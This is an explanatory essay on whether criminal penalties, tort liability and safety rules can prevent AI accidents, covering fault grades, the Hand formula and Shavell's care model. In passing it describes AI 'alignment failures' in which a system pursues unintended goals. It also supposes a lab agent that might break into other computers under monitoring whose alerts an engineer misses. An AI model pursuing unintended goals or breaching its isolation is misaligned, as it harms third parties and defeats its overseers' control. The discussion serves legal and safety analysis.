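# Can Law Prevent AI Accidents? Deterrence, Liability and Safety Rules

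## Accidents, carelessness and misuse: what the law can respond to

An AI accident is unintended harm that an AI system causes or helps to cause, such as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian or a medical system recommends the wrong dose. People disagree about whether law can make such accidents rarer. A common argument is that legal threats work on people who mean to do harm, because fear can change their choice, but do little about harm nobody chose. On that view, preventing AI accidents is a job for engineers, not legislators.

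Both kinds of law apply to fire. Under California's *Penal Code section 451*, anyone who "willfully and maliciously" burns a building, forest land or other property commits arson, and faces up to nine years in state prison if the fire causes great bodily injury. The state also requires sprinklers in new one- and two-family houses, under a code that took effect in January 2011 (CAL FIRE, *2010 California Fire and Building Standards Adopted*, 2010). The arson law acts on a person's decision to start a fire, whereas a sprinkler opens when the air around it gets hot enough, whether someone lit the fire with petrol and a match or forgot a pan on the stove.

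A sprinkler is an engineering control, a physical or technical feature that prevents or limits harm without relying on anyone's attention. The NFPA Journal (2024), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association, reports that in American home fires from 2017 to 2021, the death rate per reported fire was 89 percent lower in homes with sprinklers than in homes without any automatic extinguishing system. This figure compares homes and does not test the law. Only about 7 percent of the fires were in homes with sprinklers, and those homes may well be newer and safer in other ways. Sprinklers controlled the fire in 98 percent of the cases where they operated, which is perhaps stronger evidence.

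The sprinkler law still depends on the threat of enforcement by fire and building departments. A builder who leaves the pipes out is making a deliberate choice, possibly years before any fire.

### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade harmful conduct by the state of mind behind it. The usual American reference for these grades is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes. Suppose, for example, a company sells an AI system that recommends drug doses to hospital nurses, and a child gets ten times the right dose.

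At the top of the ladder is intent. An employee has tampered with the system so that this child will get a lethal dose, and the harm is the employee's "conscious object". (The code has a separate category, "knowingly", for someone who does not want the result but is practically certain of it. It can share the top rung here.)

Recklessness is the next level down. It means going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk. The head of product would be reckless if they read test results showing that the system confuses adult and child doses, understood that this could seriously harm a patient, and released the system on schedule anyway.

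Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. An example is a company that sells a system to hospitals without testing it on children's doses, when any sensible firm would have done so. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open casebook, reproduces the standard American test for civil cases from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of injury law. Courts look mainly at how likely the harm was, how severe it could foreseeably be, and how burdensome the precautions were. A precaution is anything that takes effort or money and makes an accident less likely or less harmful. Economists have built a formal model of care from the same quantities. Criminal negligence is harder to establish because the *Model Penal Code* requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care.

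The faultless accident is the least blameworthy case. The company tested the system thoroughly and had a pharmacist review unusual doses, but the error came from a combination of inputs that nobody could have found with reasonable effort.

The child suffers the same injury in every version. Only the tampering employee wanted it, so the reckless, negligent and faultless versions all count as accidents. But in the reckless and negligent versions, someone at the company could have prevented the overdose by acting differently.

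Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, while negligence also covers risks a company ought to have known about. AI developers learn about their systems' faults largely by testing them. A company that never runs a test cannot consciously disregard what it would have shown, though the company can still be negligent. A law that punished only recklessness would therefore give a cautious company lawyer some reason to advise against testing.

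AI also makes it harder to tell negligence from an accident that was nobody's fault. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) sorts AI failures into malfunctions, misuse and "alignment failures", in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. Lior finds malfunctions fairly easy to deal with, because the damage is usually of a kind the company should have expected. Alignment failures are harder, because experts constantly warn about them but hardly anyone can foresee the particular failure. Lior argues that courts should ask whether this general type of failure was foreseeable, since AI companies know the problem exists and sell their products anyway.

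Whether an alignment failure counts as foreseeable depends on how specifically the company must have foreseen it. Almost every failure is foreseeable if it is enough to foresee that a system might somehow pursue the wrong goal, but almost none are if the company must have foreseen the specific failure. Even when a harm was foreseeable, the company was negligent only if there was also a precaution worth taking.

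### Two senses of "accident"

The word "accident" can mean that nobody intended the harm, or that nobody could have avoided it. In *BMJ bans "accidents"* (2001), Davis and Pless announced that the British Medical Journal would stop using the word inappropriately for injuries and the events that cause them. They argued that readers often take an accident to be unpredictable and therefore unavoidable, whereas most injuries are predictable and preventable. They allowed that lightning and earthquakes might be exceptions, though people can sometimes stay away from places where these are a danger.

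The public is less confused by the word "accident" than the editors feared. For *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, Girasek (1999) surveyed 943 American adults by telephone. Eighty-three percent associated the word with preventability and only 26 percent thought that fate controlled accidents, although 71 percent thought that accidents could not be predicted. The word mostly conveyed that the event was unintended. A later review, *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?* (Girasek, 2023), gathered eleven studies from seven countries, in which between 56 and 89 percent of respondents saw such events as preventable. Two of the studies swapped "accident" for "injury" and found no difference in the answers.

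Courts have had more trouble with the word "accident", partly because lawyers put "unavoidable" in front of it. In October 1999, Howard Fry was setting out barrels beside a Maryland interstate when roof trusses overhanging a passing truck struck his head and killed him. The load was about eleven and a half feet wide, and roadworks had narrowed the lane to eleven feet. The driver could do nothing by the time he saw Fry in his mirror. The trial judge instructed the jury on "unavoidable accident", and the jury found for the defendants.

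Maryland's highest court overturned the verdict. Raker (2003), in *Fry v. Carter*, wrote for the court that the issue was whether the driver had been negligent under all the circumstances, not whether he could have avoided Fry at the last minute. The driver knew about the construction and had passed a warning sign about a mile back. A jury could have found that he should have changed lanes then, or slowed down more than he did. Raker used a phrase from earlier case law to describe the situation that the instruction obscures, one "in which disaster has then, too late, become unavoidable". The court barred Maryland judges from giving the instruction in any future negligence case, as almost half the states had already done. It did not find the driver negligent, and it left defence lawyers free to argue that reasonable care would not have saved Fry.

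Much of the dispute over AI accidents depends on what people mean by "accident." If the word means something unavoidable, neither law nor engineering can prevent accidents. If it means something unintended, it covers the truck driver and the company that never tested its dosing system. The claim that law cannot influence them is then about how people behave, and evidence could support or refute it.

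On an intermediate reading, some accidents are unavoidable given what anyone knows today, and only research will change that. I would expect a careful defender of engineering to prefer this reading, except that people rarely use the word "accident" so carefully.

A penalty cannot give a developer knowledge that nobody has, but it might affect whether the developer releases the system before that knowledge exists.

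### Misuse, accident and structure

Researchers who study AI risk commonly divide it into misuse and accident. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and explicitly excludes accidents and incompetent use. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. This is slightly narrower than unintended harm, since a system can work exactly as designed and still hurt someone because an operator was careless.

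Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing risks into misuse and accidents left something out, because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the system or the system going wrong. They proposed adding structural risk, which comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but contested account, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to bring on the war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. A risk is structural when changing one person's behaviour would leave the danger much the same.

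Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

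The death was an accident in that nobody intended it, but people chose to disable the brake. The case counts against leaving safety to engineering alone, because the engineering control existed and people turned it off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that better engineering might have helped but that somebody also had to change the pressures, which countries often do through regulation and liability. They added that regulators tend to lack the resources and competence to do this well.

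### The legal instruments

Criminal penalties are fines or prison terms that the state imposes for forbidden conduct. They work by deterrence, which means preventing conduct through the expectation of a penalty or a bill for damages, and their severity usually depends on how much the offender was at fault. In California, arson of forest land carries two, four or six years in prison. The state's *Penal Code Section 452* (2024) sets a prison term of 16 months, two years or three years for burning the same land recklessly, with a shorter jail term or a fine as alternatives. Some offences require no fault, though the *Model Penal Code* limits these to minor violations and to offences under other statutes where the legislature plainly intended to require none.

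Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under California's *Health and Safety Code section 13007*, a person who negligently lets a fire escape onto a neighbour's land owes the neighbour for the damage, even without malice. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they took all reasonable care. This branch of law routinely deals with unintended harm. The American Law Institute's *Torts Liability Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010), the part of the *Restatement* that contains the negligence test, covers "accidental personal injury and property damage". However, courts can compensate victims for accidents without preventing any.

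Safety rules are legal requirements that apply before any harm occurs, such as standards, permits, inspections and duties to report. An inspector can check for a sprinkler without judging anyone's state of mind. But someone must decide in advance which buildings need sprinklers, and legislators make exceptions. The California State Fire Marshal's *Automatic Residential Fire Sprinkler System Requirements for Accessory Dwelling Units* (2017) explains one exception, for small second homes on a plot where the main house has no sprinklers and is not required to have them.

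The choice of liability standard affects how much of an activity people undertake (the activity level) as well as how carefully they do it. Land managers sometimes burn undergrowth on purpose so that a later wildfire has less fuel. According to the UC ANR Fire Network's *Prescribed Fire Liability in California* (2026), strict liability laws are the least favourable to this practice and gross negligence laws are the most favourable. In 2021, California adopted a gross negligence standard for the cost of putting out burns that escape. A tougher standard could mean fewer escaped burns but also less of the burning that limits wildfires. AI developers make a similar argument when they say that liability would keep useful systems off the market. But if a system is dangerous enough, the public may want a lower activity level.

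For AI, the choice of liability standard may also decide whether victims can win. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many legal scholars expect AI decisions to be too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a product defect in ordinary cases, but Lior thinks existing doctrines are flexible enough to handle these cases. If proof is as difficult as those scholars expect, a negligence standard would do little to deter carelessness by AI companies, and preventing accidents would depend more on strict liability or safety rules.

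### Where the positions part

People who argue about AI accidents take four main positions. Some hold that legal threats cannot deter accidents, because nobody decides to cause them, and leave prevention to engineering. Defenders of liability answer that companies take more care when they have to pay for the harm their carelessness causes. Advocates of safety rules have less faith in liability, which applies only after the harm, and want the law to require engineering controls beforehand. Critics of blame worry that punishment and lawsuits lead people to hide their mistakes, including near misses (failures that could have caused serious harm but did not), so engineers never hear about the faults they need to fix.

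A person can hold more than one of these views, for instance by wanting compulsory controls and also fearing blame. The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts. People disagree about whether accidents usually result from decisions that somebody could have made differently, as the Uber crash did, and whether accident rates fall when companies face liability. They also disagree about which safety rules have lowered those rates, since a rule can cost a lot and prevent very little. The hardest question to settle is whether answers from roads, factories and hospitals hold for AI systems, and for harm so large that the company responsible could never pay for it.

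## The argument that threats cannot prevent accidents

People often claim in passing that law stops wrongdoers but not accidents. One example is a comment by a user called zeshen on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or something about as bad.) Zeshen suggested better safety protocols to prevent deaths caused by mistaking a real gun for a prop, but better legislation and security to prevent school shootings.

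zeshen meant this as a rough guide and said that the real cases were more complicated, so it would be unfair to hang a whole theory on the comment. The version below is a reconstruction, and it tries to make the argument as strong as possible.

1. A legal threat prevents harm by changing a choice. Someone considers an act, thinks of the penalty or the bill for damages, and decides against it.
2. Nobody chooses an accident. The person who causes it does not want the harm and often has not noticed the danger.
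3. So at the moment when someone could still stop the accident, the threat has no choice to work on.
4. People go on making mistakes however much they fear the consequences, but a well-designed system can keep a mistake from hurting anyone.
5. Therefore the way to prevent accidents is to change the system, which is a job for engineers.

The argument is, if anything, stronger when people already care about safety, because a threat then adds little. Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, reviewed legal scholars' objections to the idea that tort law (the law of civil liability for injuries) deters anyone. One was that tort law may be superfluous because people have other reasons to be careful. A speeding driver risks her own life, most people have a conscience, and customers avoid products they know to be dangerous. If the fear of dying does not make a driver pay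 attention, the possibility of a lawsuit is unlikely to.

Schwartz thought this was a fair point about drivers and pilots but a poor one about doctors and manufacturers, whose mistakes endanger other people rather than themselves. A company that sells a dosing system to hospitals is in the same position as those manufacturers. A company whose system might kill everyone is also endangering itself, but Krueger doubts that the shared danger helps much, since most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

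The premise about human error is familiar from medicine. MDDI's *Reducing Medical Errors with Benign Failures* (2003), an article in the medical device trade press, describes a proposal by a researcher named Grout to design hospital processes so that they fail harmlessly before a patient gets hurt. Grout's reason was that "no amount of punishment, berating, finger-pointing, or guilt will eliminate human error". That is surely right, but if punishment cut errors by a fifth, the law would be preventing accidents even though some errors remained.

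### Hall, Hart and the careless driver

Criminal lawyers had much the same argument in the 1960s, over whether the state should punish people for harm they caused without noticing the risk. Hall (1963) argued in *Negligent Behavior Should Be Excluded from Penal Liability* that it should not. Brady's reply, *Punishment for Negligence* (1972), summarises Hall's view that threats cannot deter an inadvertent offender, because only someone who intends or foresees the harm has the opportunity to consider the punishment. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, quoted by Schwartz, asked, "How, in the nature of things, can punishment for inadvertence serve to deter?"

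The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered this argument with the example of a man who drives with one arm round his girlfriend's neck, gazing into her eyes instead of at the road. A court punishes him for careless driving, although he protests that he "just didn't think". The next time he drives, he may remember the punishment and tell himself to pay attention. He never weighs a fine against the pleasure of driving badly, because he never meant to drive badly. The threat prods him into using his faculties. Hart called it "more like a goad than a guide", and suspected that law works this way more often than people think.

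Brady found this persuasive. On his account, Hall had assumed that a threat deters only if a person thinks of the penalty just as he is about to offend. The *Model Penal Code* had also rejected that assumption, on the ground that knowing about the penalty gives people a further motive to take care before they act.

Hall also thought that most negligence came from traits such as a dull mind or awkwardness, that even a callous adult could not help a character formed in childhood, and that occasional punishment would not change that character. Brady pointed out that all of this applies equally to a dim, quick-tempered man who deliberately hits someone, whom Hall was willing to punish. Hall asked why, if punishing negligence works, the *Model Penal Code* prescribed such light penalties for it. Brady replied that the penalties reflect blame as well as deterrence, and that a careless person deserves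 less punishment than a malicious one, even if a harsher sentence would frighten more people into taking care.

Hart's answer only works for people who could have taken care. Another of his examples is a railway signalman who goes off to play cards and forgets about the 10:15 train. If the man has normal memory and intelligence, he could have avoided the mistake. Hart wanted courts to ask both whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken and whether the accused was capable of taking them. He was concerned with fairness, but deterrence has the same limit, since no threat could have prevented the dosing error in the version where nobody was at fault.

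Hart showed that threats can work on careless people, but not that they often do. He says only that it is "not absurd" to hope that the driver will improve. His examples are also easy ones, since the driver chose to put his arm round his girlfriend and the signalman chose to leave his post. A harder case would be a signalman who stays at his post all night and pulls the wrong lever at four in the morning.

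### Lapses and the decisions behind them

Schwartz mostly conceded the point about inadvertent negligence, which he had long believed the law deters only imperfectly. But he thought that people who know lapses are costly develop habits that prevent most of them, and that they have some control over which habits they develop.

He also noticed that much negligence is chosen rather than inadvertent. Drivers may take their eyes off the road absent-mindedly, but those who speed or drink have often decided to. A homeowner who leaves a swimming pool unfenced has also made a considered choice, unlike one who overlooks a roller skate in the hallway. A factory defect may begin with a moment's inattention on the assembly line, but the manufacturer decides how much quality control to do, and Schwartz says quality control can catch most such defects.

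The factory is the most useful of these examples for AI because a worker makes the mistake, but managers decide how many inspectors to hire. A law meant to prevent defects can target the managers' decision without having to frighten the worker.

Howard Latin (1985), in *Problem-Solving Behavior and Theories of Tort Liability*, based a theory of liability on a similar distinction between people who are deliberately working on a risk and people who are not thinking about it. He argued that changing the liability rules has little effect on how inattentive people behave, so the law should tend to put the cost on a party who is likely to be paying attention to the risk.

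Large companies seem the most likely to take liability into account. Critics of tort law say that ordinary people do not know the rules and may ignore a small chance of a huge bill. Schwartz agreed that few Californians who rent apartments know when they are liable to an injured guest. But big institutions are the defendants in a large share of injury cases, and he expected them to be reasonably good at estimating their legal risk. An AI company with a legal department should be able to do the same, at least where the law is clear.

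### Durable and nondurable precautions

*The American Negligence Rule* (Grady 2019) distinguishes between durable and nondurable precautions to describe what the law can influence. A durable precaution, such as a fence or a fire escape, is something a person buys once or rarely that provides safety for a long time. A nondurable precaution is one that somebody has to repeat, such as checking the blind spot before every lane change. Grady compares durable precautions to capital and nondurable precautions to labour.

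Most activities need both safety equipment and human attention, just as they need both capital and labour. For example, somebody has to check that the last section of a fire escape still drops to the ground when a person steps on it. Sometimes one can substitute for the other. A sensor can monitor a blind spot, and brightly coloured strings on surgical sponges make it less important to count them perfectly.

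Grady also distinguishes a faulty plan from a "compliance error", which is a mistake in carrying out a good plan. A surgical team's plan is faulty if it doesn't require someone to count the sponges going into the patient and count them again before the surgeon closes the wound. If the plan requires this and someone miscounts once, that is a compliance error.

Law should influence durable precautions more easily, partly because people choose them deliberately. A company decides once whether to put up a fence, probably in a meeting and knowing the price, and a threat can change that decision. An experienced driver checks a blind spot thousands of times a year, hardly choosing to do it, and will sometimes forget.

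Proof is easier too, because a court can see whether there was a fence and estimate what one would have cost. Grady argues that it is much harder to judge somebody by one missed repetition of a precaution. A sponge left in a patient may mean that the team was careless, or it may be one of the rare errors that happen even with sensible care. He notes that NASA has lost rockets to human error after spending millions of dollars to avoid it.

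Punishing every lapse can also backfire. In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, Cooter and Porat note that reasonable people lapse from time to time, and argue that making doctors and drivers pay for such lapses distorts their incentives to take care, as well as manufacturers' incentives. In *Technology & Torts*, De Mot and Depoorter (2010) add the mental effort of remembering to Grady's theory. In their model, the risk of liability is itself a distraction that interferes with memory, so a legal threat can add to the mental burden that causes forgetting.

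According to Grady, American courts let juries forgive almost any kind of negligence. Juries have excused surgeons who left instruments inside patients and motorists who ran into the car in front without explanation. They can also forgive the lack of a durable precaution, as when one jury excused a grocery store that had not put down anti-slip runners, although its own safety standards required them. Yet courts hardly ever stop a jury from imposing liability for a routine lapse, even when the defendant's overall level of care was sensible, so the same lapse can lead to heavy damages or none. Grady sees signs that courts don't let juries forgive someone who deliberately goes without a durable precaution or a safety plan that was clearly worth having, but he says such cases are rare.

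Schwartz doubted one part of the theory, Grady's earlier suggestion that people decide in advance how attentive to be, much as they might set a thermostat. If Schwartz is right, threats affect attention even less than Grady supposed, and the gap between fences and blind spots is wider.

### Two precautions in an AI laboratory

Suppose a laboratory is training an AI agent that can write and run its own code, and worries that the agent will break into other people's computers. One precaution is network isolation, which means the training machines have no internet connection. Another is monitoring, in which software flags suspicious behaviour and an engineer reads every alert.

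Isolation is a durable precaution that somebody has to approve. It costs money and slows the researchers down, so the decision is probably deliberate, and the threat of a fine or lawsuit could plausibly change it.

Reading alerts is a nondurable precaution, meaning that the engineer has to repeat it for every alert. Suppose an engineer gets 200 alerts per shift and misses one in a thousand, which would be impressive. The chance of missing at least one in a shift is about 18 percent, and over thirty shifts the engineer would miss about six. Even if the threat of prosecution halved the rate of misses, which is probably optimistic, the engineer would still miss about three. Most missed alerts would be false alarms, but missing a single real one could be enough to cause an accident.

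The argument therefore looks about right for the individual engineer but much weaker for the company, which decides how many alerts one person has to read, whether a second person checks them, and whether the training run stops automatically when nobody responds. The company makes these decisions deliberately, so it has a reason to make them differently if it would have to pay for a break-in.

This exposes a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Even if only a change to the system will prevent the accident, somebody has to choose to make that change, and threats work on choices according to the argument's own premises. The argument supports a particular kind of precaution but leaves open what would get a company to pay for it.

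Durable precautions also work only until someone undoes them. An engineer might open a temporary connection to download software and forget to close it, which would be an ordinary lapse. Or a manager might remove the isolation because a competitor is catching up, which would be closer to what happened with Uber's emergency brake.

A defender of the argument can reply that AI developers have few durable precautions available. Builders know how to make a fire escape, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will pursue the goals its developers intended. Where no durable precaution exists, a threat can at most make a company hold back the release, and the threat would have to be large if the company expects to make billions.

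### Krueger's objection to the word "accident"

Krueger disputes the premise that nobody chooses an accident. He expects "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment of AI systems", which he considers the default for any unregulated technology that can seriously harm outsiders. He argues that calling the resulting harm an accident absolves the people who built and released the system, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. He also objects to the term "misuse", because it suggests that someone wanted the disaster, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

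Much of the thread underneath revisits whether "accident" means unintended or unavoidable. Steven Byrnes imagined a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. Nobody would call that driver blameless. The word reminded Olivier Coutu of a child who has broken a vase and hopes to escape blame.

Other replies concerned what would happen if people stopped using the word "accident". Byrnes finds that newcomers keep assuming the danger is somebody deliberately using AI to kill people, however often he says otherwise, and he needs some way to tell them that it isn't. Rob Bensinger worried that if "recklessness" replaced "accident", researchers who don't feel reckless at work might conclude that the warning is meant for someone else.

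Rohin Shah thought the objection applied instead to the word "structural", which sounds as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and also blame Boeing for them. Krueger called this a good point, but said that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful.

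Krueger's remark that "a known side-effect is not an accident" matters more than the dispute over wording. A person can choose a risk without choosing the harm. The reckless head of product in the dosing example made the kind of choice that a threat is meant to change. If most AI disasters would begin that way, the premise that nobody chooses an accident is true but has little bearing on whether threats can prevent them.

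Krueger's post offers no cases to show whether most of them would. Seb Farquhar, another commenter, read him as saying that negligent but unintended events might make up most of the danger. Someone who expects the danger to come mainly from unforeseeable failures will find the original argument more convincing.

Krueger's emphasis on incentives also complicates a simple belief in deterrence. If competition makes companies careless, a threat against one of them may only shift the work to a rival. A rule that binds all of them would do more to prevent accidents.

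### How well law deters people who mean it

The analogy between tort law and criminal law tends to rest on an unexamined assumption that criminal law deters. Schwartz remarks that the scholars who doubt that tort law deters generally do not doubt that criminal law does. They have some reasons for treating the two differently, since criminals usually know that what they are doing is forbidden, and nobody can buy insurance against prison. But their agreement is not evidence that criminal law deters.

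Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) supplied the standard model, in which an offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. In the simplest version, a person offends if *g* > *p* × *f*, where *g* is the gain, *p* the probability of punishment and *f* the penalty in money. Someone who stands to gain $1,000 from a fraud, with a 2 percent chance of a $20,000 fine, faces an expected penalty of $400 and goes ahead. Raising either the chance to 6 percent or the fine to $60,000 would make the expected penalty $1,200 and stop him.

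The inequality applies even if the offender does not want to hurt anyone. The gain could be the money a company saves by skipping a precaution.

In practice, the certainty and severity of punishment differ in how well they deter, although in theory they are interchangeable for someone who is neutral about risk. Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence for certainty, by which he meant mainly the chance of getting caught. He found little sign that making long prison sentences longer deterred enough crime to justify the cost.

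The law is not obviously better at catching deliberate wrongdoers than people who cause accidents. Burglars try not to leave evidence and often get away with it, while a truck driver who kills a man beside a motorway is usually caught. AI accidents may be harder to trace than truck accidents, but a company that releases a product under its own name is at least easier to find than an anonymous hacker.

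Some of the best evidence on punishment comes from drink-driving. Benjamin Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, used breath-test records from Washington State, where penalties jump at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent and again at 0.15. Drivers just above a threshold are probably much like those just below it, so a difference in their later behaviour is likely to come from the punishment. Drivers just over 0.08 were up to 2 percentage points, or about 17 percent, less likely to reoffend than those just under it. Crossing 0.15 cut reoffending by about one further percentage point, or 9 percent.

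These effects are solid but not huge, and they measure how punishment affects people the police have already caught, which is not quite the same as how a threat affects everyone else. Drink-driving laws exist to prevent crashes that drivers don't intend, and they do it by punishing the earlier choice to drive drunk. Hansen's study is therefore evidence that law can deter deliberate offences, and evidence against the claim that threats cannot work when the harm is unintended.

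A study of computer crime is closer to AI misuse. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas, Clayton and colleagues, 2019) examined services that knock a website offline for a small fee by flooding it with traffic, using five years of attack data to track the effects of police action. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Shutting down a single service reduced attacks only briefly. Wider disruption worked better. An FBI-led operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the closure of many sites, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

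It is hard to say how much of that was deterrence. Some customers may have been frightened, but others simply found the website they used was gone. With those customers, the police prevented deliberate harm by changing the system, which is what the argument recommends for accidents.

Threats are less effective against accidents than against deliberate wrongdoing, but the difference is too small to support the argument. They probably do little to stop a tired engineer from missing an alert, and much less than they do to stop a person considering fraud. But there is no obvious reason why the law should have less effect on decisions made beforehand, such as whether to isolate the network or how many alerts to give one engineer, than it has on drunk driving, though that effect is modest. Schwartz similarly concluded that tort law deters a meaningful amount of carelessness, but much less than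 economic models predict.

How far the argument holds depends on how many accidents begin with a decision and how many with a lapse, though probably most involve both. The argument is stronger when it is harder to find anyone who could have decided differently, and strongest when an AI failure surprises even a careful company.

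## The case for liability: making carelessness expensive

Economists who study accident law assume that nobody wants the accident. They study how much people spend on safety beforehand, and who pays when they spend too little. A company that saves money by skipping a test while strangers bear the risk will tend to skip too many tests, even if it regrets the injuries. If it has to pay for those injuries, skipping the test may no longer save it money.

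Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, gave the classic statement of this view in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi thought that, justice aside, accident law should minimise the sum of two costs, the harm accidents do and the expense of avoiding them. The expense counts because people accept some risk to avoid it. No country limits cars to five miles an hour, for example, though doing so would prevent nearly all road deaths. Calabresi wanted whoever could avoid accidents most cheaply to pay for them. Dangerous products would then cost more, and people would buy fewer of them even if they never thought about accident law.

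### The Hand formula

The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge and sank it. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps.

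Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the bargee's absence was careless, in which case the barge's owner would bear part of the loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand wrote that a precaution is due when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. Hand put no numbers in. But the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and tugs were constantly moving barges about in a hurry, so he concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

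Suppose a bargee costs $50 a day and eliminates a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of losing $100,000. The expected saving is $100 a day, so the owner should pay for the bargee. If the bargee would only halve the risk, the expected saving falls to $50 a day, which equals the bargee's cost. *P* should therefore measure how much the precaution lowers the probability of the loss.

Richard Posner, in *A Theory of Negligence* (1972), read 1,528 American appeal decisions from 1875 to 1905 and argued that courts had been applying roughly this test long before Hand wrote it down. Even if he was right about how judges decided cases, people may not have taken more care as a result.

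### Shavell's model of care

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, worked out what a self-interested company would do under different liability rules. In the model, *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *H* is the harm if an accident happens. The total cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. A company that can adjust its spending dollar by dollar should stop when another dollar of care would reduce the expected harm by less than a dollar.

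Shavell's textbook illustration has three levels of care. Suppose these are three amounts of testing that the dosing system's company could do for each hospital it sells to. All amounts are in thousands of dollars, and an accident would cause a harm of 100.

| Care | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
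| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is best. High care would prevent more accidents, but it costs 3 more than moderate care and reduces the expected harm by only 2 more. The Hand formula gives the same answer if the court compares each level of care with the one below it. A court that compared high care only with no care would wrongly require high care, because it costs 6 and reduces the expected harm by 7.

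If the company never has to pay for accidents, its only cost is testing, so it does none. Under a negligence rule, a court that follows the Hand formula will treat moderate testing as the standard of care. The company then expects to pay 15 in damages if it does no testing. If it meets the standard, it owes no damages and pays only for the testing, which costs 3 for a moderate amount and 6 for a lot, so it chooses moderate testing. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident, so its costs are the totals in the last column, and it again chooses moderate testing.

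The two liability rules lead to the same amount of testing, but the remaining 10 in expected harm falls on the patients under negligence and on the company under strict liability. Who bears the harm affects how many hospitals the company sells to.

| Rule | Care chosen | Company's cost per hospital | Harm left with patients | Company sells if the sale earns more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 0 | 15 | 0 |
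| Negligence | Moderate | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Strict liability | Moderate | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Suppose the company would earn 8, before these costs, from a sale to a small hospital. Under negligence it makes the sale and gains 5, while the patients bear an expected loss of 10. If the 8 is the whole benefit of the sale, society is worse off overall. Strict liability stops the sale, because the company would be paying 13 to earn 8. Only strict liability limits the amount of activity as well as encouraging care.

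Courts also need to know less under strict liability. To decide whether the company was negligent, a judge or jury needs roughly all the information in the first table, and the company may be the only party that has it. Under strict liability, they need to know only whether the system caused the harm and how large the harm was.

The advantage shrinks when victims can also take precautions. A hospital that is sure of full compensation has less reason to have a pharmacist check the doses, although courts can reduce the damages of a careless victim. The arithmetic also holds only if the company can pay, which no company could after a large enough disaster.

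### Negligence or strict liability for AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence law will fail for AI at the activity level, meaning the choice of whether and how much to do something risky. If an SUV driver runs someone over, the court will consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. They would check whether the company had done the standard tests and safety training, but not whether it was reasonable to build and release such a system at all.

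Weil would therefore apply to AI the rule that covers dynamite and pet tigers. American law calls an activity "abnormally dangerous" if it is uncommon and remains very risky even when people are careful, and whoever engages in it must pay for the harm even if no one proves fault. AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so a company could follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. Sometimes it would be more responsible to hold the model back until the techniques improve, and a company that expects to pay for harm even if it followed best practice has a financial reason to consider waiting. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne similarly asks, from the perspective of legal practice, whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties.

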